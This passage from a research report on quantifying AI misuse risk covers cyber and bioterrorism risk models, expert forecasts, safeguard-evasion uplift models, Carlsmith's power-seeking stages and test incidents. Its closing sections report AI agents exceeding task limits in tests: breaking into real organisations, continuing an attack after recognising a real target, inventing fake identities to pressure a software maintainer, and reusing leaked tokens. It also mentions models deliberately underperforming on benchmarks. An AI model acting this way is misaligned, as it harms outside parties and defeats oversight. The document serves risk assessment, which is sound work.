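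The method captures less of each expert's own uncertainty. An expert may be unsure whether AI helps hackers much at all, in which case her estimates for the steps are probably all too high or all too low. But a run that uses her estimates draws each factor separately from the range she gave for it. High draws for some steps then tend to offset low draws for others, so the result looks more certain than she is.

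### Nine scenarios

The nine scenarios use RAND's scale of attackers, which runs from amateurs (level 1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (level 5). SaferAI compared the damage in a world without useful AI to the damage in a world where attackers had the best AI of about October 2025. At that time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, and the top score on BountyBench was 12.5%.

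| Attacker level | Attack | Estimated damage with 2025 AI, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher (the largest rise) |
| 2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a website with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
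| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage by a leading state | Lower |

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 best guesses, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of capability, along with ranges and reasons. They then discussed their answers as a group and estimated everything again.

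The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities diverged further as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of capability. These answers could be the experts' opinions, but the experts may also have been tired or found the question too hard to answer.

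For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In the small-company scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were all 70% too low, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3% of what it should be. The human experts estimated far larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times larger. A panel can therefore look accurate on most individual questions and still give a very different overall answer if its errors are all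 in the same direction.

We don't know which panel was more accurate. The human average was above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high outcomes raised it.

The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce damage are doubtful too. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. SaferAI calculates the average of a quantity as

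**(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6**

A baseline with a best guess of 10 and a range from 1 to 100 has an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. The estimated damage more than halves solely because the range narrowed.

AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones across the scenarios. The largest contributor to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought that attackers who made more attempts would face infrastructure limits and a greater risk of arrest. Estimated damage rose further for an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

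Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the comparisons may still help set priorities, such as which step of an attack to defend first. The "2025 AI" column is also out of date. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench for their own model because leading AI systems solved about 93% of it. For factors that depend on Cybench, the estimates for a fully solved benchmark are now more relevant.

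### What the SaferAI models leave out

The risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that people could still jailbreak leading AI models. They suggest that future versions multiply the estimates by the probability that an attacker gets access. Without that factor, the estimates describe P(T | C) for an AI model whose safeguards don't work.

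SaferAI's model assumes that defenders don't respond. SaferAI expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do, and leaves better defences to later work. The model also treats every step as a complete success or failure, although a clumsy break-in may succeed and still make the attacker easier to catch later.

The number of attackers and the probability of success both rise with benchmark performance, so the models capture some of the dependence between them. But if two AI systems have the same benchmark results, one may still be more useful to criminals, which would probably attract more attempts and make each attempt more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure this covariance. Cox objected to the same omission in terrorism models.

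If testers fail to bring out what an AI system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, the benchmark result will be too low, and all four factors estimated from it will be wrong. If each factor should be 1.5 times higher, the damage estimate is too low by a factor of about five (1.5⁴). Murray and colleagues expect that such benchmark errors would matter more than any other uncertainty if the models included them.

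Dividing an attack into more steps makes each step easier to match to a benchmark, but the modellers then have to specify exactly how the attack proceeds, and they will miss some of the methods that real attackers find. An expert who directly estimates whether a state's hackers would get into a network can allow for methods that nobody has listed.

The totals probably understate the contribution of rare disasters. The experts gave ranges for average damage, and it is hard to judge intuitively how much a few enormous attacks should add to an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such attacks separately.

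### Measuring the whole chain, or modelling the attacker

Anterola and colleagues use nearly the same formula as SaferAI in their attempt to set common thresholds for AI companies. The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps, as the chain rule requires. But they admit that they neglect correlation across the steps and do not adjust the probabilities for the attacker's skill, so the numbers in the formula may be wrong even if the formula is right.

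For a takeover of a company network, they take their step probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware scenario and estimate about an 8% chance of success. Plausible changes to just two of the steps move this estimate between 5% and 12%. For their damage totals, they instead use tests in which an AI agent attempts a complete 32-step attack on a simulated company. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs.

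Measuring the whole attack avoids having to assume how the steps depend on each other, just as testing two safeguards together does for safeguards. But ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (it could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%), and success in a simulation doesn't show that the attack would work against a real company.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cyber damage a year if defenders did not use AI. Nearly three-quarters of this would come from common attacks by less skilled criminals. These figures depend on the researchers' own assumptions, including how they divided an uncertain $500 billion baseline among kinds of attack.

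They then multiply the damage by a multiplier for release conditions, which is 1 for public access. Getting the damage below $1 billion would require restrictions that cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. But a safeguard that stopped every low-skilled criminal and no skilled ones would still leave about $18 billion in damage. A single multiplier would hide this difference, so each group of attackers needs its own. The most general version of their equation allows a separate multiplier for each kind of attack.

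For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues make every step conditional on the attacker's level of expertise, because a team that can complete one difficult laboratory stage probably has the skills for the next. In the example with skilled and unskilled hackers, this means calculating 0.9⁵ for the skilled half (59%) and 0.1⁵ for the unskilled half (0.001%), then averaging to get 30%. The structure is better than that of their cyber model, but they have too little evidence to fill in the numbers. (The section on expert forecasts covers estimates of biological risk.)

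*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing such relationships in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Tables of conditional probabilities give the strength of these influences. For example, an AI model's autonomy might influence how many targets an attacker can handle at once.

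In the example with two kinds of hacker, the network would have one node for skill, with arrows to all five steps. It would give the correct 30% without anybody having to estimate how each step affects the next. It could also be used to estimate an attacker's skill from the steps he has completed. The probability that he is skilled would start at 50% and rise to 99% after he completed two steps.

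SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but much simpler ones. They give the overall chance of success but cannot, for example, give the probability of one step if another fails. Jackson and colleagues want networks that can compute such conditional probabilities and that assessors update as evidence comes in.

Finding the numbers is difficult. If five quantities with three possible values each all influence a sixth, the sixth quantity's table needs 3⁵ = 243 probability distributions. SaferAI's experts found it demanding to make 50 estimates. Jackson and colleagues suggest starting with small networks and weighting each expert's opinion as if it were a certain amount of data, so that real data can gradually replace it. They accept that there may not be enough evidence to inform a complex network, and that nobody yet has a dataset to check one against. As one check, they propose testing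 whether a network would have predicted recent AI-assisted hacking campaigns from the information available beforehand.

They prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes, because the structure of a fault tree is hard to update. They also argue that simulation typically needs established historical data. SaferAI's work suggests that the three methods can be combined, since it puts small fault trees inside a Bayesian network and runs simulations on experts' estimates.

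In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues took a simpler approach, adapting the nuclear industry's method of probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Their formula, as Murray and colleagues quote it, is the same as P(C) × P(T | C) × P(harm | C, T), with misuse as the trigger. Assessors choose broad likelihood bands instead of exact probabilities.

Bands better reflect how little assessors know and require far fewer estimates than a network, but they become very wide when multiplied. If each of three factors has a tenfold range, their product has a thousandfold range. The ends of that range are unlikely if the three errors are independent, but much more likely if all three estimates rest on the same judgement about the AI system. The formula conditions each probability correctly, but the assessor still has to estimate P(T | C) from evidence about attackers and safeguards.

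### How much time safeguards cost an attacker

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., May 2025) addresses the factor that SaferAI left out. In it, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant's safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. The developer has red-teamers try to evade the safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. It then enters this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort deters attackers.

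The calculation therefore needs red-teaming to measure how long safeguards take to evade, and expert judgment about how much time attackers would be willing to spend. Both are needed because a safeguard that takes three days to evade stops almost everyone who would give up after an hour but does little to stop people with months to spare.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people would try to misuse the assistant in a year if it had no safeguards, and 10 of them would succeed. With safeguards, 800 would spend up to an hour trying to get past them, 150 up to a day, and 50 up to a week. If willingness to spend time were unrelated to skill, everyone who persisted would have the same 1% chance of success.

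But more persistent attackers may also be more skilled. Suppose the chance of success is 0.25% for attackers who would give up after an hour, 2% for those who would spend a day and 10% for those who would spend a week. The total without safeguards is still 10 successes (2 + 3 + 5).

| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Attackers who persist | Successes if skill and persistence are unrelated | Successes if persistent attackers are more skilled |
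|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Half a day | 200 | 2 | 8 |
| Three days | 50 | 0.5 | 5 |

Safeguards that take three days to evade deter 95% of attackers. If skill and persistence are unrelated, they also prevent 95% of successful attacks. But if the persistent attackers are also the skilled ones, the safeguards prevent only half of successful attacks. In that case, a developer that assumed skill and persistence were unrelated would estimate the remaining harm at a tenth of its true level, even if it had measured both the evasion time and attackers' patience perfectly.

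The dependence could also be negative. A skilled criminal may have other tools and little patience with a chatbot that refuses, while an amateur with no alternative may keep trying. In that case the safeguards would prevent more than 95% of the successes. The developer should also leave out attackers who would have succeeded without the assistant, because the assistant did not cause that harm. Many of them are probably in the skilled group, so leaving them out would shrink the difference between the last two columns.

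Skill may also reduce the time needed. What takes a professional red-teamer three days could take a beginner months, in which case the safeguards would stop far more beginners than the table suggests. Persistence and skill would then be even harder to separate, because the people who get through would be both more patient and faster.

All these calculations also assume that nobody publishes a working jailbreak. If a published jailbreak cut the time needed from three days to a few minutes, the expected number of successes would double from 5 to 10 in the right-hand column and rise twentyfold in the column where skill and persistence are unrelated. The developer in the safety case keeps updating its estimate while the assistant is in use, so it could notice that the time had fallen and respond.

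The same problem arises if safeguards are added to SaferAI's damage estimates. Multiplying each estimate by the average share of attackers who get past the safeguards, 5% in the three-day example, would give too low an answer when those attackers are also better at the rest of the attack. SaferAI's scenarios already separate amateurs from professional criminals and states, so an assessor could estimate the share of each group that gets past the safeguards and multiply it by that group's chance of success. Differences in skill within a group would still matter, but much less than the difference between an amateur and a state.

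## Expert forecasts: probabilities conditional on a capability

A model of cyberattacks can start from records of thousands of past attacks. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic with an engineered virus, and nobody is known to have permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, so estimates of these risks depend much more on expert judgement. Some surveys ask forecasters how likely a harm would be if AI reached a stated level of ability. Each answer combines P(T | C) and P(harm | C, T) in a single number.

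### An epidemic in 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest such survey. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters (people who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments), estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%.

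The forecasters also considered 13 capabilities that AI might gain. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. If AI reached this level by the first quarter of 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* put the risk in 2028 at 1.5%, five times the baseline. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

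In another scenario, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, but at 0.4% if AI companies kept the weights of their best models private and protected those models against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The companies' measures lower P(T | C), and screening lowers P(harm | C, T).

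The influenza scenario got a lower median forecast (1.25%) than the troubleshooting-test scenario (1.5%). This is odd, because half of non-experts being able to make a live virus seems far more dangerous than a high score on a troubleshooting test. With only 46 experts, the difference may be noise. But the experts may also have been reacting more to the general idea of dangerous AI than to the details of each scenario.

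### When the condition comes true

The law of total probability connects the baseline to the conditional forecasts. If E is the epidemic and V is the event that AI matches the virologists in time, then

**P(E) = P(V) × P(E | V) + P(not V) × P(E | not V)**

Consider one forecaster who gives the median answers, 0.3% for P(E) and 1.5% for P(E | V). She can't consistently think V more than 20% likely, because V would then contribute more than 0.3% by itself. If she thinks it 10% likely, V contributes 0.15%, and the other 0.15% has to come from the worlds without V, where the risk is about 0.17%. Half of her baseline then comes from a development she considers unlikely. (The medians of a group don't have to fit together like this, because they may come from different people.)

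V has since happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team of virologists by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can help people with limited training perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks.

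With P(V) equal to 1, the second half of the equation drops out. A forecaster who keeps her conditional answer should raise her estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, even though she has learned nothing about terrorists or safeguards. If the capability is certain, all the remaining uncertainty is about whether anyone triggers it and what happens next.

However, a test score is only evidence about C. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, access to models that included o3 did not significantly change the main outcome. The condition in the influenza scenario is closer to C, and nobody has shown that AI meets it.

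The 1.5% also doesn't measure how much harm the tested ability would cause. An expert who imagines AI passing the test by early 2026 is imagining faster progress than she expected, so she may also assume AI will be much stronger by 2028.

A later survey suggests that forecasters don't simply adopt their conditional forecasts once the condition is met. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a human-caused outbreak in 2028. AI had already matched the virologists by the time of the survey, but the median forecast was 0.3%, not the earlier conditional forecast of 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the groups differed and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

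Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts of the risk given different results from a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. A straight line fits these forecasts well and implies a risk of about 0.19% that doesn't depend on how many novices succeed, plus about 0.02 percentage points for each extra 1% of novices who do. The forecast risk therefore rises only about fourfold when the success rate rises tenfold, from 5% to 50%.

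### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a similar risk from its parts. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. His report covers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people whom no state or terrorist organisation directs, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000. He calculates:

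**Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × rate of attempts × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic**

Operational success means getting the materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus.

In his main AI scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. AI also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The scenario includes no new safeguards.

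| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year, now | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million people per year, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
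| Successful releases per year, now | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Successful releases per year, with AI | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.010 |

The last two rows are products of the figures above them. They add up to about 0.008 releases a year now and 0.057 with AI. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the annual risk is about 0.16% now and 1.1% with AI. His simulations, which draw each factor from a range, give 0.15% and 1.0%.

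AI also changes who poses the risk. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of it now but only about a fifth in the AI scenario.

The rate of attempts is the hardest factor to estimate because there are few cases. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, is the suspected sender of the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, but anthrax does not cause epidemics. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly failed to make biological weapons before it turned to sarin gas, but it had too many members to count as a lone wolf.

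Righetti therefore looked for people who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. He settled on about two cases in 30 years among people with science degrees, or roughly 0.01 attempts per million people per year. He also used the rate of attempts by Americans to assassinate their president, about 0.1 per million, as a guide. His estimate for graduates, 0.03, lies between the two, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

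Public records may miss many attempts. They list only about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti that the true number was more than ten a year.

The final ranges are wide too. The annual probability of an epidemic is between 0.02% and 1.4% now, and between 0.15% and 13% with AI. Expected annual deaths rise from about 2,000 (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) with AI. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, the probability would rise only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected annual deaths would reach about 52,000 because each epidemic would be deadlier.

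These central figures appear to be medians of the simulations, and in a distribution this lopsided the average is much higher. If the results are roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average is about four times the median in both scenarios. The average is the right figure for weighing the cost of safeguards against the lives they would save.

The result also depends on the probability of operational success for people without doctorates, which Righetti gives variously as 26% in some tables, 33% in another and 50% in the text. At 50%, the annual risk with AI would be about 2%.

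AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues for a much larger effect, with the chance of a deliberate release growing by orders of magnitude if AI gave hundreds of millions of people the skills that a few hundred top virologists have now. In Righetti's model, 89,000 people can already make and release a virus, and AI raises that to 981,000. The two differ more on how many people are dangerous without AI than on AI itself.

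### Where the model treats ability and intent as independent

Righetti's model links ability to intent in two ways. People with biology PhDs are more able than other graduates and, by his estimate, ten times as likely to try. In the AI scenario, he also doubles the rate of attempts by people without doctorates, because more of them might try if they expected to succeed. Without this doubling, the figures in the table would give an annual risk of 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

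Within each group, however, the independence assumption means that people who could make the virus are as likely to try as people who couldn't. If graduates who could succeed were three times as likely to try as those who couldn't, the estimate for graduates in the AI scenario would have to be about two and a half times as high.

A trial could also overstate how much AI helps attackers, if its volunteers are more persistent than real attackers. The trial would measure the 10-point gain on volunteers, but the model applies it to the one graduate in 17 million who would attempt an attack. Righetti estimates that only 32% of attackers who put in a month's work would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year.

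Righetti warns that ignoring interactions between ability and intent could make the total much too low, and he suggests that later models link the two formally.

Righetti treats another dependence, between laboratory success and operational success, more carefully. People who succeed at difficult laboratory work are probably unusually capable, so they should also be better than average at avoiding detection. If AI makes the laboratory work easier, less capable people will succeed at it, and the average operational success of those who do should fall. But AI would also help them plan. Righetti assumes these effects cancel out, so operational success is the same in both scenarios.

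Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, somewhat below Righetti's, and some individuals' ranges didn't overlap. The agreement between the medians is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read his reasoning first. The superforecasters had also all taken part in the institute's survey, which Righetti had used for some of his inputs.

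### Six stages to catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind for loss of control in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six stages and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
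| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

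The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Modest changes to the probabilities of several stages can produce a change of that size. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five stages raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%.

### Do stages make the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the way a list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. His example was a 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each.

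The main criticism of multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is that people fail to condition each one on the earlier stages, as can happen with the steps of a cyberattack. If surviving the first stage had raised Trump's chance at each of the others to 80%, he would have had a 16% chance overall. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people have probably misunderstood these systems badly, so they are less likely to regain control. A forecaster who pictures today's world at every stage will miss this. People also hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100%, and the shortfalls compound when the probabilities are multiplied.

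The other criticism is that a list of stages describes only one route to catastrophe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, argued in 2022 that catastrophe from AI is disjunctive, meaning that many different failures could each lead to it. Carlsmith's product, for example, leaves out catastrophes that people cause by deliberately misusing AI.

Defenders of staged estimates reply that the arithmetic is valid because it is only the chain rule. If Silver's estimate was too low, they argue, the error came from the probabilities he assigned to the stages. A forecaster who guessed 2% directly would have been just as wrong, and the guess would have been harder to correct. With Carlsmith's table, a critic can identify exactly which number to dispute.

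Reviewers of an early draft of Righetti's report noticed that he should estimate operational success only for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory. They could see the mistake because the two stages were separate, and he raised the estimate. He also showed reviewers the overall probability they got by multiplying their own estimates, then asked for their overall judgement. Several chose a different figure, but the model generally approximated their final answers well.

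The defence is convincing about the mathematics, but it doesn't address the psychological objection. If people regularly give conditional probabilities that are too low, adding stages makes the underestimate larger even though every multiplication is correct. Listing many routes to disaster can cause the opposite error. Someone who gives each of ten routes a 5% probability will get a total that is too high if most of them deserve far less. One check is to estimate the same risk with few stages and with many, and to investigate if the answers differ widely.

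### Accidents in which every part works

Safety engineers have a different objection. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems containing AI can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended, so methods that look for broken components may miss the danger. It recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method in safety-critical industries. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, and look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances.

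For example, suppose a shop lets an AI agent refund customers up to $10,000 a day in total. The agent refunds every complaint that looks genuine. A separate program emails the manager if the total passes the limit, and she reads her email each morning. One night a false rumour of a product recall brings in thousands of complaints, and by morning the agent has paid out $1 million. The agent, the program and the manager all did what the shop expected. An assessor who multiplied their failure rates would have got a tiny number unrelated to the actual danger.

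An assessor can answer this objection by assigning probabilities to events instead of components. Once somebody has spotted the problem, the assessor can estimate how often complaints surge overnight and how likely it is that nobody reads the warning in time. Carlsmith's stages are already events, so the objection applies less to him than to a calculation that multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards. STPA can't replace these probabilities, because it identifies dangerous interactions without estimating how likely they are. A company that has to keep a risk below 1 in 20,000 needs both STPA and probability estimates.

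Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers a simple control system in operation and doesn't yet fully address groups of AI agents or systems that improve themselves, where unexpected interactions seem most likely. They leave open whether it could apply to AI whose general abilities match or exceed those of people.

Neither method can assign a probability to an interaction that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. It proposes that some teams write detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters separately estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb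 at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

Considering more scenarios should mean fewer routes to harm are missed, but it won't necessarily raise the total estimate. Carpenter and colleagues argue that working through a frightening scenario in detail can show that it is implausible.

### How accurate have the forecasters been?

The two biological surveys give limited evidence of how accurate these forecasts are. Experts predicted that AI would match virologists on a written test at least five years later than it did. But forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory.

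| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, even though they knew the most about the work. Parry and colleagues caution that this is weak evidence, because the groups were small and a single trial is a noisy test.

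The errors are consistent with each other if experts expected skill on tests to carry over to the laboratory more readily than it did. In that case, the 1.5% forecast would also be too high, because it depends on what experts thought a high score on the virology test would mean in practice.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their accuracy is a weak reason to prefer their lower estimates, because predicting a laboratory trial is a different skill from predicting what terrorists will do. Before the forecasters learned the results, the middle half of all the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

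Events will rarely show which of these forecasts was right. If one forecaster puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, a year without an epidemic is only about 1% more likely if the lower figure is right, and ten such years are about 13% more likely. Forecasts about trials are much easier to check. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030.

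## Incidents and monitored runs: what observed events show about triggering

Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic can't be checked against past cases, but AI-assisted break-ins have already happened. By August 2026, AI agents had attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to, and a group of spies had used an AI coding tool against about thirty targets. These events are the most direct evidence about triggering, but most incident reports leave out information an assessor needs to estimate a probability from them.

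### Events, opportunities and conditions

To estimate P(T | C) from incidents, an assessor needs the number of events, the number of occasions on which such an event could have happened, and the conditions at the time. Incident reports usually give only the number of events. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, summarises a case in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The summary doesn't give the number of tests, so this could have happened in three tests out of ten or three out of a million.

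Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of the runs, or about 1 in 23,500, had led to a break-in. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000.

Even this rate depends on which runs count as opportunities. The models reached the internet because a mistake had left a connection open in tests built by Irregular, a security company that works with AI developers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs had a working connection. If only 1 in 100 did, the rate among those runs would be about 1 in 235.

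Four of the six runs also came from a single exercise, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. Counting those four as one event leaves three events, and the plausible range becomes 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a real website in an Irregular test because of the same kind of coincidence. Shared test design can therefore make failures correlated across different developers' models.

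METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to establish which models were involved in an incident, under what conditions and with which safeguards, according to The Decoder. In Anthropic's six runs, the usual misuse filters were off and the instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. The models mostly mistook the real companies for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, whereas an unreleased research model stopped. A rate that combines these cases is a poor measure of how often a model would knowingly attack a real company.

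### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated company networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

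Ten of the 122 runs were affected, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. The 19 actions average 0.156 per run, which is higher than the chance that a run contains any because some runs contained more than one.

The difference shows that the actions were clustered. Suppose each of the 19 actions had been equally likely to occur in any run, independently of the others. The chance that a particular run contained none of them would be (121/122)¹⁹, or about 0.855. The expected number of affected runs would then be

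**122 × (1 − 0.855) ≈ 18**

The actual number was 10. If the actions had been independent, the chance of 10 or fewer affected runs would have been less than 1 in 10 million.

Differences between the models explain part of the clustering.

| Model | Runs | Runs affected | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
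| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, all in 9 of its 43 runs. If the actions had been spread independently across those runs, we would expect them to occur in about 14, and they would occur in so few only about once in 3,000 times. So the actions were clustered even within one model's runs. This makes sense, because an agent that has created a fake identity will probably go on to use it. The amount of clustering also depends on the investigators, who could have counted a long deception as one action or as several.

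The runs weren't independent of each other either. AISI reports that one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. Sol might not have done this if AISI had tested it alone.

The runs are not fully independent, so the intervals in the table are too narrow. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 61 independent runs, 5 of them affected, the interval would widen to about 3% to 18%.

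### Why 8% is not the rate in ordinary use

The 8.2% partly reflects how many times AISI ran each model. At the rates in the table, 122 runs of Mythos 5 would produce about 26 affected runs, and 122 runs of Sol would produce three or four. The other five models had no affected runs, which could mean that they were better behaved or that they lacked the skill to try.

The test conditions also made unsanctioned actions more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to intervene immediately. The task was very hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. However, AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed.

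AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way. In its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, more explicit instructions cut attacks thirtyfold. OpenAI's preliminary results from a different hacking test suggest that the instructions and software from its products could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100-fold.

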